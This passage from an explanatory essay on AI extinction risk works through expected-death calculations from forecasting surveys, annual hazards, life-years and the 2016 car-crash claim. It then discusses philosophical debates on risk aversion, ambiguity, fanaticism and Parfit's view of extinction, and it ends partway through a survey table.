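| Probability over 80 years | Share of people killed | Expected deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Everyone | 8 million | 100,000 |
| 1% | Everyone | 80 million | 1 million |
| 10% | A tenth | 80 million | 1 million |
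| 10% | Half | 400 million | 5 million |
| 10% | Everyone | 800 million | 10 million |

The formula multiplies three inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the expected deaths. A 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies gives the same expected deaths as a 1% chance that everyone dies. The row in which half of humanity dies is close to Ryan Greenblatt's guess of how many people an AI takeover would kill on average.

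### Comparison with current causes of death

WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. The formula can also run backwards, to find how likely extinction would have to be to match each of these:

| Cause of death | Deaths per year | Chance of extinction within 80 years with the same average |
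|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 610,000 | 0.6% |
| Road crashes | About 1.2 million | 1.2% |
| All causes | About 60 million | 60% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should therefore expect it to cause, on average, more deaths than malaria and slightly fewer than road crashes. They would have to put the chance above 60% to expect more deaths from AI than from everything else combined.

These comparisons assume that today's death rates will last for 80 years, which is unlikely for malaria. According to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year but progress* (2025), vaccines, better bed nets and other new tools helped prevent about a million malaria deaths in 2024, although resistance to malaria drugs is rising. If deaths fell steadily to zero over the 80 years, malaria would kill an average of 305,000 people a year, and a 0.3% chance of extinction would cause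 as many expected deaths.

### Expected deaths from the 2022 tournament

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave separate probabilities for AI killing more than 10% of humanity and for AI causing extinction, but they didn't forecast how many people would die in a catastrophe that fell short of extinction. Their answers therefore give a range of expected deaths, depending on whether such a catastrophe kills 10% of people, nearly everyone, or some number in between.

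The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, which leaves 9% for catastrophes that people survive. With 8 billion people, the low total is:

(3% × 8 billion) + (9% × 800 million) = 240 million + 72 million = 312 million

The high total is 12% of 8 billion, or 960 million. The same method, applied to the superforecasters' probabilities of 2.13% and 0.38%, gives a low total of about 44 million and a high total of about 170 million. The tournament took place 78 years before 2100, so the yearly averages are the totals divided by 78.

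Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, also gives separate results for the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The organisers rewarded this skill because they couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right. The table includes the top fifth of each group by this measure.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Expected deaths | Average per year |
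|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 312–960 million | 4.0–12.3 million |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 44–170 million | 0.6–2.2 million |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 41–240 million | 0.5–3.1 million |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 21–146 million | 0.3–1.9 million |

The experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave much lower figures than experts as a whole, and their range overlaps with the superforecasters'. But there were only five of them. Superforecasters are also a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so being good at guessing what they think may have little to do with being good at predicting what AI will do.

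Even the lowest total in the table, 21 million, comes to about 270,000 deaths a year, a little under half the current toll of malaria. The low totals also leave out any AI disaster that kills less than a tenth of humanity. A 10% chance of a disaster that killed 5% of humanity would add 40 million expected deaths.

Subtracting one median from another gives only an approximate result. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 12% and 30%, and the chance of extinction at 4%, 1% and 3%, respectively. The medians are 12% and 3%, and subtracting them gives 9% for catastrophes that people survive. But subtracting each forecaster's chance of extinction from their chance of catastrophe gives 1%, 11% and 27%, which have a median of 11% and a mean of 13%. Subtracting means avoids this problem, because the mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means. The tournament's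 medians also come from slightly different groups, since 30 experts answered the question about catastrophe and 29 the one about extinction.

Whether AI or nuclear weapons have more expected deaths also depends on the share of people killed in a catastrophe short of extinction, which nobody forecast. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, but much less likely to cause extinction, at 0.074%. If catastrophes short of extinction kill only 10% of people, nuclear weapons have about 37 million expected deaths and AI has 44 million. If they kill nearly everyone, nuclear weapons have 320 million and AI has 170 million.

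### Can newer surveys give a better total?

The main surveys since 2022 don't separate the outcomes in the same way. The AI Impacts surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the latest median estimate of 10% would mean 800 million expected deaths if the whole 10% were extinction, and possibly none if it were all disempowerment.

The LEAP panel's question was about deaths, but it had only one threshold, 10% of humanity. The experts' median probability by 2100 was 2% with slow AI progress, which means 16–160 million expected deaths, and 10% with rapid progress, which means 80–800 million. The low end of each range is for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, and the high end is for one that kills everyone. The panel gave no probability of extinction that could narrow these ranges.

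### Converting a total probability into an annual hazard

Dividing expected deaths by 80 gives a yearly average, but dividing the probability by 80 doesn't give the exact chance of a catastrophe in each year. The event can only happen for the first time once, so each year's hazard applies only if humanity has escaped it until then. If the hazard is the same every year, the conversion is:

annual hazard = 1 − (1 − total probability)^(1 ÷ years)

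A 10% chance over 80 years means a constant annual hazard of 1 − 0.9^(1/80), or 0.13%. Simple division gives 0.125%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows with the probability. A 50% chance over 80 years means an annual hazard of 0.86%, while simple division gives 0.63%. Similarly, a hazard of 1% a year for 80 years gives a 55% chance, while simple multiplication gives 80%.

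A constant hazard is itself an assumption, and the tournament's forecasters didn't share it. They gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, from which we can work out the annual hazard of an AI catastrophe in each period:

| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Both groups thought the danger would be greatest between 2030 and 2050. If each catastrophe killed nearly everyone, the experts' forecasts would mean 3.5 million expected deaths a year up to 2030, 18.6 million a year from 2030 to 2050, and 11.2 million a year after that. The overall average would be 12.3 million a year.

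The LEAP experts' forecasts for rapid progress put more of the danger in the near future. They imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year from now until 2050, then about 0.1% a year until 2100. Part of the difference may be because these experts were told to assume that AI would be extremely capable by 2030.

### What if the risk is concentrated in the next decade?

Suppose the whole 10% chance of extinction falls within the next ten years. The annual hazard is then 1.05% instead of 0.13%. Expected deaths still total 800 million, or 10 million a year averaged over 80 years. Averaged over just the ten years, they come to 80 million a year, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes. Evan Hubinger described a danger of this kind when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

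The two patterns also imply different risks after ten safe years. A constant hazard still leaves an 8.8% chance of extinction over the remaining 70 years, while a risk concentrated in this decade would have passed.

For the same reason, if the hazard is constant, making the next decade safe would lower the total risk only from 10% to 8.8%. That would prevent about 95 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million if all the danger were in that decade. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people often overestimate the value of reducing existential risk because they confuse the risk in one period with the total over many.

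Thorstad also objects to ignoring background risk, the chance that something else causes a catastrophe first. Including it lowers AI's expected deaths, because people who die in a nuclear war can't later be killed by AI, but over 80 years the reduction is fairly small. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at about 9%, and most of the catastrophes they had in mind would leave most people alive. Even if all of them killed everyone before AI could, AI's expected deaths would fall by less than a tenth.

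The choice of end year can matter more. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200, so stopping at 2100 leaves out two thirds of the risk. The experts gave 6% and 7%, so stopping at 2100 leaves out very little of the risk they forecast.

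### A growing population

The totals so far are based on a constant world population of 8 billion, but the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A 10% chance that everyone dies would mean about 1.03 billion expected deaths at that peak, compared with 830 million in 2026.

If the event is equally likely in any of the next 80 years, the calculation should use the average population over that period. If the population grows steadily to 10.3 billion by 2084 and changes little afterwards, the average is about 9.6 billion. A 1% chance of extinction then means 96 million expected deaths instead of 80 million.

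The population projections are also uncertain. *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a United Nations press release published by Scoop, gives a figure for 2100 that is about 700 million, or 6%, lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. Over the same decade, the UN's estimate of the chance of a peak this century rose from about 30% to 80%, according to its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). These changes are small compared with the gap in estimates of the probability of extinction, where the experts' figure is eight times the superforecasters'. Rounding the population to 8 billion therefore does little harm, provided the answer is not reported to three significant figures.

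### Deaths or life-years?

Almost everyone alive today will die within 80 years, whatever happens with AI, so an AI catastrophe would change when they die but hardly change how many of them die by 2106. In *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (2016), the statistician Salil Mehta argues that adding a rare catastrophe to a list of causes of death requires lowering the numbers for the other causes, since each person dies only once.

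Life-years lost are a better measure of the harm, because they count how much longer the victims would have lived. A five-year-old who dies may lose seventy years, and a ninety-year-old only a few.

Suppose people alive today have an average of 45 years left. Mehta gives slightly lower figures, 43 years for Americans and 37 for Indians. These appear to be life expectancy at birth minus average age. That method slightly underestimates the years left, because childhood deaths lower life expectancy at birth, and people who have reached thirty have already survived childhood.

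If a catastrophe happens in the next 80 years and is equally likely in any of them, a person with 45 years left to live has a 45-in-80 chance of being alive when it comes. On average, about 56% of people alive today would die in it. A 1% chance of extinction during those 80 years means about 45 million expected deaths among people alive today. If the world population stays at 8 billion, the total is 80 million expected deaths, and the other 35 million are among people not yet born.

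Calculating life-years also requires knowing how much people's remaining lifetimes vary. As a rough approximation, assume they are spread evenly between 0 and 90 years. Someone with 20 years left has only a one-in-four chance of being alive at the time of the catastrophe, and would lose 10 years on average if they were. Someone with 80 years left would almost certainly be alive, and would lose 40. The average loss over all of today's people, including those who would already have died, is about 17 years each. The table shows the effect of a 1% chance of extinction with different timing:

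| When extinction might happen | Expected deaths | Deaths of people alive today | Life-years lost by people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 80 million | 80 million | 3.6 billion |
| Any year in the next 10 | 80 million | About 76 million | About 3.2 billion |
| Any year in the next 80 | 80 million | About 45 million | About 1.3 billion |

Expected deaths are the same in every row, but people alive today lose more than twice as many life-years when the risk is concentrated in the next decade as when the same risk is spread over 80 years. Most of this difference disappears if we also count the years lost by people born later, because whoever is alive when the catastrophe happens loses the rest of their life.

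Counting life-years instead of deaths also narrows the gap between AI and malaria. Most people who die of malaria are young children, who might otherwise have lived about 60 more years. At 610,000 deaths a year, that is about 37 million life-years lost annually. A 1% chance of extinction from AI over 80 years averages one million expected deaths a year. At 45 years lost per death, that is 45 million life-years. Both figures include all victims, whenever they were born. The expected annual loss from AI is therefore about 20% greater than the loss from malaria in life-years, compared with about 60% greater in deaths.

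None of these figures subtracts deaths that AI might prevent, for example by helping to cure diseases.

### The car-crash claim

In April 2016, The Atlantic reported that the average person was over five times more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) at two research groups in Oxford. It was based on a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. An American's annual chance of dying in a car crash was 1 in 9,395, or about 0.011%.

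Other journalists repeated the comparison over longer periods. In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an* Extinction Event, Geier (2016) compared a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century with a 1-in-120 chance of dying in a car crash over a lifetime. He gave 1 in 120 as 1.2%, but it is 0.8%. The 9.5% follows from a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, since 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%.

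Mehta objected that this compared a century of one risk with a lifetime of the other. He was right, but correcting the mistake makes little difference. Over the 43 years he thought the average American had left, a 0.1% annual risk of extinction would add up to 4.2%, about nine times the roughly 0.46% risk of a fatal car crash.

He also argued that rare events are less likely early in a period, and partly for this reason he cut the 0.1% to 0.02%. That argument is wrong if the hazard is constant, because the chance that the event happens in the next year then stays the same until it happens. Only the chance that it has already happened grows with time.

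The main problem was the 0.1% itself, which came from the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. Stern's team needed a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it comes. Economists often discount future income at several per cent a year, but discounting lives the same way has strange results. At 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture given in May.

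Stern's team thought the only good ethical reason to give future people's wellbeing less weight was that those people might never exist. They therefore treated this part of the discount rate as an annual hazard of extinction. If the rate is δ, the chance that humanity is still around after t years is e^(−δt). They worked out what several rates would imply:

| Annual rate | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
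|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 39.3% |
| 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 1.5% | 77.7% |

They chose 0.1% for their later calculations and argued that the case for anything higher was weak. They hadn't tried to measure the risk of extinction, and they said that even a chance of almost 10% per century "seems high". They wrote that if that chance had applied in the past, it would be remarkable that humanity had lasted this long.

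*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* traces how this assumption came to look like a finding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote in their main text that Stern's team had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. In a large summary quotation on its own page, they called the same number an "estimate" and added the comparison with car crashes. The Atlantic's reporter then built his article around it.

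A critic on Tumblr pointed out where the number had come from. Within days of the report's release, Cotton-Barratt's team published a correction that accepted the main criticism and linked to the critic's post, according to Cook (2016) in *The end is nigh!*. The Atlantic changed its article and added a note explaining that it had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate. The note itself misstated the annual chance as .01, or 1%, instead of 0.1%.

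Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that people easily misapply probabilities produced for another purpose, such as setting a discount rate or drawing attention to a problem. Something similar happened in 2004, when journalists widely reported a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths from an influenza pandemic as a prediction by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An economist at the agency had produced the range by putting a set of assumptions into a computer program.

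The result of the car-crash comparison varies among actual forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, or about 0.013% a year, which is slightly higher than the American car-crash death rate of 0.011%. The AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI alone at 3%, or about 0.039% a year, which is about 3.5 times the car-crash rate. These extinction rates are based on people's opinions, unlike the car-crash rate, which is based on recorded deaths.

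## Can an average describe an event that kills everyone or no one?

Imagine two futures for a world of 8 billion people. In one, some danger is certain to kill a million people every year for 80 years. In the other, there is a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone during those 80 years and a 99% chance that it kills nobody. Both futures have 80 million expected deaths.

| | Steady deaths | All-or-nothing risk |
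|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Most likely toll | 80 million | 0 |
| Worst possible toll | 80 million | 8 billion |
| Standard deviation, a measure of spread | 0 | About 800 million |
| Risk to each person, if chance picks the victims | About 1% | 1% |

The average equals the actual toll when deaths are steady, but it is a toll that cannot happen when the risk is all-or-nothing. It also leaves out what survivors could do. With steady deaths, people would have decades to study the danger, and there would always be billions of others to run the hospitals and raise the orphans. Extinction would leave nobody to do this work and would prevent all later generations from existing.

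### The case for treating them alike

The simplest reason to treat the two futures alike is that each death is equally bad, however many other people die. A woman killed in a catastrophe loses as much as a woman killed alone in a car crash. If so, 8 billion deaths are 100 times as bad as 80 million, and a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths should count the same as 80 million deaths for certain.

That last step needs a rule for handling chances, and the usual one is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and the theory ranks choices by their average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out four conditions, or axioms, that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to support the theory in 1944:

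- Completeness: a person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four axioms ranks gambles as if they were averaging some set of utilities. But the axioms don't determine what those utilities are, so someone could accept all four and still think each extra death is worse than the one before. If the badness of an event rose with the square of the number of deaths, the all-or-nothing risk would be 100 times as bad as the steady deaths. The case for treating the two as equally bad therefore depends on both the axioms and the belief that each death is equally bad.

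### Does an average need a long run?

An insurance company can rely on averages because it insures thousands of houses, and in most years the number of fires is close to what it expected. Humanity has only one world. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to face another risk, so good and bad outcomes can never even out over time.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that its axioms apply to single choices and don't require repetition. People also take probabilities seriously when they face a danger only once. Someone forced to play a single round of Russian roulette would much rather have one bullet than three, even though they will never see an average result.

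Some philosophers argue that even people who dislike risk should follow averages, because each of their choices is one of many. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson tests this with a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble cures 1.01 people on average, slightly more than the certain option. A person who squares the probability of success before multiplying would value the gamble at only 0.01 cures and choose the certain cure. But if the same person planned 11 such choices together, they would value taking the gamble every time above taking the certain cure every time.

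Wilkinson proves that something similar happens for a wide range of choices, but two exceptions matter here. His result requires one option to have a better average, and the two futures above have equal averages. A risk-averse person would keep preferring the steady deaths however often they faced that choice. The result also fails when one decision has far higher stakes than all the others, and few decisions have higher stakes than one that might kill everyone. The lack of a long run removes one common reason for trusting the average, but it doesn't prove that the average is the wrong guide.

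### Catastrophe aversion and fairness

People who prefer the steady deaths show catastrophe aversion, which means they prefer to avoid very large death tolls even when the expected deaths are the same. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that this preference conflicts with another attractive idea, that people should share risks equally.

Suppose two people are in danger. In the first case, one of them will certainly die and the other is safe. In the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both cases have one expected death. Sharing the risk seems fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both people die and a 25% chance that neither does. Anyone who chooses it for fairness is choosing a gamble over one certain death. Keeney showed that, in general, anyone who values equal risks in this way must prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a certain number with the same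 average. He also pointed out that expected deaths can't help make risks fairer, since the total is the same however unequally people share the danger.

*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports a test in which people chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population and a small, independent risk to everyone that averaged one death. In a large population, the shared risk has about a 26% chance of killing two or more people. The results suggest that most people were averse to catastrophe, at least in choices of this kind. This is some evidence about ordinary attitudes, but people who would rather avoid a second death might feel differently about the eight-billionth death.

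Keeney's proof assumes that the risks to different people are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* argues that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes. If a single coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each has a 50% risk and exactly one dies, so the conflict disappears.

People's risks of dying in an AI catastrophe that kills everyone are perfectly correlated, because either everybody dies or nobody does. If chance also picked the million victims each year in the steady future, everyone would face about the same risk in both futures, and fairness would be no reason to prefer either. But if the steady deaths fell mainly on young children in poor countries, as malaria deaths do, fairness would be a reason to prefer the all-or-nothing risk.

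### A rule for people who dislike risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) calculates an option's value by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a number that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In expected utility theory, that number is the chance itself. A risk-averse person uses a smaller number, such as the chance squared.

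For the all-or-nothing risk, the worst outcome is 8 billion deaths, and there is a 99% chance of avoiding all of them. Squaring 0.99 gives 0.9801, so the calculation is:

−8 billion + (0.9801 × 8 billion) = −159 million

The gamble is therefore as bad as 159 million certain deaths, about twice as bad as the steady future. Raising the 0.99 to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring it gives 120 million, and cubing it gives 238 million.

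Squaring can at most double the weight of the worst outcome. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts gave extinction a probability eight times as high as the superforecasters did, so whose forecast a person accepts may matter more than how much they dislike risk.

Buchak's rule breaks the independence axiom, and some critics object that people who follow it could accept a guaranteed loss or turn down a guaranteed gain. She argues that none of these objections shows that her rule is irrational. There is no agreed answer, but someone who accepts her view can still use expected deaths as a starting point and adjust the figure for their attitude to risk.

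### Can risk aversion favour extinction?

If only the number of deaths matters, extinction is the worst possible outcome, and disliking risk is a reason to try harder to prevent it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches the opposite conclusion by including a worse outcome, in which humanity survives for a billion years but most people live in constant pain, perhaps because a small group has enslaved them.

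Pettigrew compares this miserable future with an equally long one in which nearly everyone is very happy. In his model, the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and 100 times as likely. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to futures of middling value. Preventing extinction makes every other kind of future slightly more likely, including the miserable one. Expected utility theory still favours preventing extinction, because the happy future is so much more likely than the miserable one.

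The balance changes for someone moderately risk-averse, who raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 under Buchak's rule:

| Future | Probability | Weight under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is still 100 times less likely. For this person, a charity that worked towards a peaceful end to humanity would be better than one that tried to prevent extinction. Pettigrew neither endorses nor rejects that conclusion. He thinks many readers will see it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions that led to it, such as measuring a future by its total pleasure and pain.

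His result holds for other probabilities of extinction, but it depends on what the charities do. If both also spend some of their money on making good futures more likely, preventing extinction soon becomes the better choice for the moderately risk-averse person. Someone who squares the probabilities would need a much larger improvement in the chance of a good future to make the same choice.

Pettigrew also has an argument meant to apply even to people who don't mind risk. He thinks a lead climber who can't consult the others on her rope should turn back if some of them would be unwilling to risk a serious fall. Similarly, he argues, people whose choices affect future generations should give extra weight to the most cautious members of those generations.

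Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that there is a simpler reason for the climber to turn back, which is that it is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their consent. They also doubt that anyone can defer to future people's attitudes to risk when today's choices affect who those people will be. In one example, a woman can have a cautious child now or a bold child later. The cautious child would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, while the bold child would certainly have a satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

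Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also have a more practical objection. Anyone worried about a miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule. However much someone dislikes risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good or middling future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also think humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily, and that trying to cause extinction by more violent means, including a rush towards dangerous AI, might leave people alive in a worse world.

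These are good replies to the practical conclusion, but they don't remove the underlying problem. The implications of risk aversion for extinction depend on whether extinction is the worst outcome being considered.

### When nobody knows the probability

So far the 1% has been a known probability, like the odds on a roulette wheel. But forecasters disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe and have little data to settle the question. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and many people dislike it even more than risk with known odds.

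The classic example is an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, most people would rather bet on red than on black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices, because the first makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 and the second only if there are more. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

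One response is to use a range in place of a single probability. The two groups' medians in the 2022 tournament give a range of 0.38% to 3% for extinction, or 30 million to 240 million expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to choose with such a range:

| Rule | Expected deaths to use |
|---|---|
| Assume the worst probability in the range | 240 million |
| Give the best and worst equal weight | 135 million |
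| Give 60% weight to a best estimate of 1% and 40% to the worst | 144 million |

Under any of these rules, the AI risk counts as more serious than 80 million certain deaths. But the result of the most cautious rule depends entirely on who sets the range. If the range also had to include one forecaster's estimate of 50%, the figure would rise to 4 billion, even if everyone else thought that forecaster was wrong.

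Disliking ambiguity can also be a reason to do less about AI. Suppose a government could either save a million people for certain or fund safety research that would lower the risk of extinction by between 0 and 0.1 percentage points. A reduction in the middle of that range would save 4 million people on average. But a government that assumed the worst would expect the research to achieve nothing, so it would choose to save the million. Thorstad lists ambiguity aversion among the possible objections to spending on existential risk. A cautious person therefore has to decide whether they worry more about underestimating the danger or about wasting money.

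### Pascal's mugging

Averages also give odd results when the probability is extremely small. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to kill 8 billion people unless a passer-by hands over her wallet. She thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected deaths are only 0.008. He then claims he can also kill 10^20 people on other worlds he controls. If her probability stays the same, the expected deaths rise to 100 million, and he can raise them further by claiming a larger population.

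Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. They use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme outcome can outweigh anything else. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it for disasters as the claim that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

The obvious way to avoid this problem is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in 2019, and the idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. This approach would let the passer-by keep her wallet, but it needs a cut-off, and any cut-off creates other difficulties.

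Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of valuing gambles has at least one serious flaw. In their example, someone who is certain to save one life is offered a 99% chance of saving a thousand instead, then a chance 99% as large of saving a million, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 2,000 swaps they have traded the certainty of saving one life for a roughly one in 500 million chance of saving anyone.

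Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends trading the first gamble for the last. They call it timid if it refuses a swap at some point, because it then lets people turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to accept every swap but deny that the last gamble is better than the first, which gives up transitivity.

Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism with what he calls the Indology argument. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism but cares about the total amount of good in history, including how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. She may know that she would choose the safe option over the risky one whatever she learned about their lives. Yet if she doesn't do the research, her uncertainty about the past can make the risky option the better choice. Many people would find this result uncomfortable but easier to accept than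 handing over the wallet.

### Is worrying about AI fanatical?

The charge of fanaticism doesn't apply to anyone who puts the risk at several per cent. The average American has about a 0.5% chance of dying in a car crash over the rest of their life, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave an existential catastrophe from AI a 0.12% chance, which is 1,200 times a cut-off of one in a million.

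Counting only people alive today also limits how many expected deaths a tiny probability of extinction can produce. With a population of 8 billion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which is less than one certain death. The very large numbers come from including future generations. Nick Bostrom has claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, which Thorstad considers misleading. If only today's population counts, the same reduction would save 80 lives on average.

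The objection to using an average is harder to dismiss when one person is deciding what to do. Suppose a researcher's career would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives in expectation, which is a good career by most standards, but the researcher's work will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

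A cut-off of one in a million would rule out that career if applied to the chance that this particular researcher prevents extinction, which is far smaller, but not if applied to the chance of extinction itself, which is about 1% with or without the researcher. If ten million people could each lower the risk by one in a billion, together they could remove the whole 1%, but nobody would act if each ignored their own contribution as too small. The same cut-off would also rule out wearing a seat belt on any given day, since an American's daily chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 3.4 million.

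A better objection is that nobody can measure such small effects. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. To save one expected life, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by one in 8 billion. No experiment could detect a change that small, and some projects might even make AI more dangerous. Donors to AI safety therefore have to rely on arguments, without anything like the crash statistics that show seat belts help.

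### Do people care in proportion to the number of deaths?

Feelings are an unreliable guide to which of the two futures is worse, because concern usually rises much more slowly than the number of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000, and when it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. People were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 per life in the smaller case and $100 in the larger one.

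A well-known survey found even less sensitivity to numbers when the victims were birds. People said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each group saw only one of the three numbers of birds.

In a related 2007 experiment by Slovic and two colleagues, people gave more to a single named child than to a cause described with statistics about millions of hungry people. A later replication with about a thousand participants found no such difference. The experiment compared a named child with statistics, not small numbers with large ones, so the failed replication doesn't show that people respond fully to larger numbers.

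If someone's concern grew only with the square root of the number of deaths, 8 billion deaths would feel only ten times as bad as 80 million. A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths would then feel a tenth as bad as the steady 80 million deaths, although the expected deaths are the same.

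## Is the death of everyone worse than the sum of the deaths?

A count of expected deaths gives the last person to die the same weight as the first. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of what is bad about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order from best to worst, but Parfit asked which of the two gaps is larger. He expected most people to choose the gap between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the gap between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

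Counting deaths gives the opposite answer. In a world of 8 billion people, the first gap is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large.

Parfit was thinking about how much time humanity may have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people might rebuild, and humanity could still have the rest of that history.

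Parfit thought two very different groups of people would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happy lives still to come. People who care little about that sum but value science, art and progress towards a just world would regret the loss of future centuries' achievements. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

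Parfit's ranking requires the survivors to have a chance of recovery above about one half. If the chance were only one in three, humanity would already lose two thirds of its expected future in the 99% war, and the gap between peace and that war would be larger than the gap between that war and extinction. A chance above one half may be reasonable to assume after a nuclear war, but less so after an AI takeover.

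### Do most people agree with Parfit?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's question to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first and second or the second and third were further apart. In the basic version, only 23% of the British participants who reached that question chose the gap between 80% and 100%.

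Other participants saw one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it died out, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. The last promised survivors a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage in each group who thought the second gap was larger:

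| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
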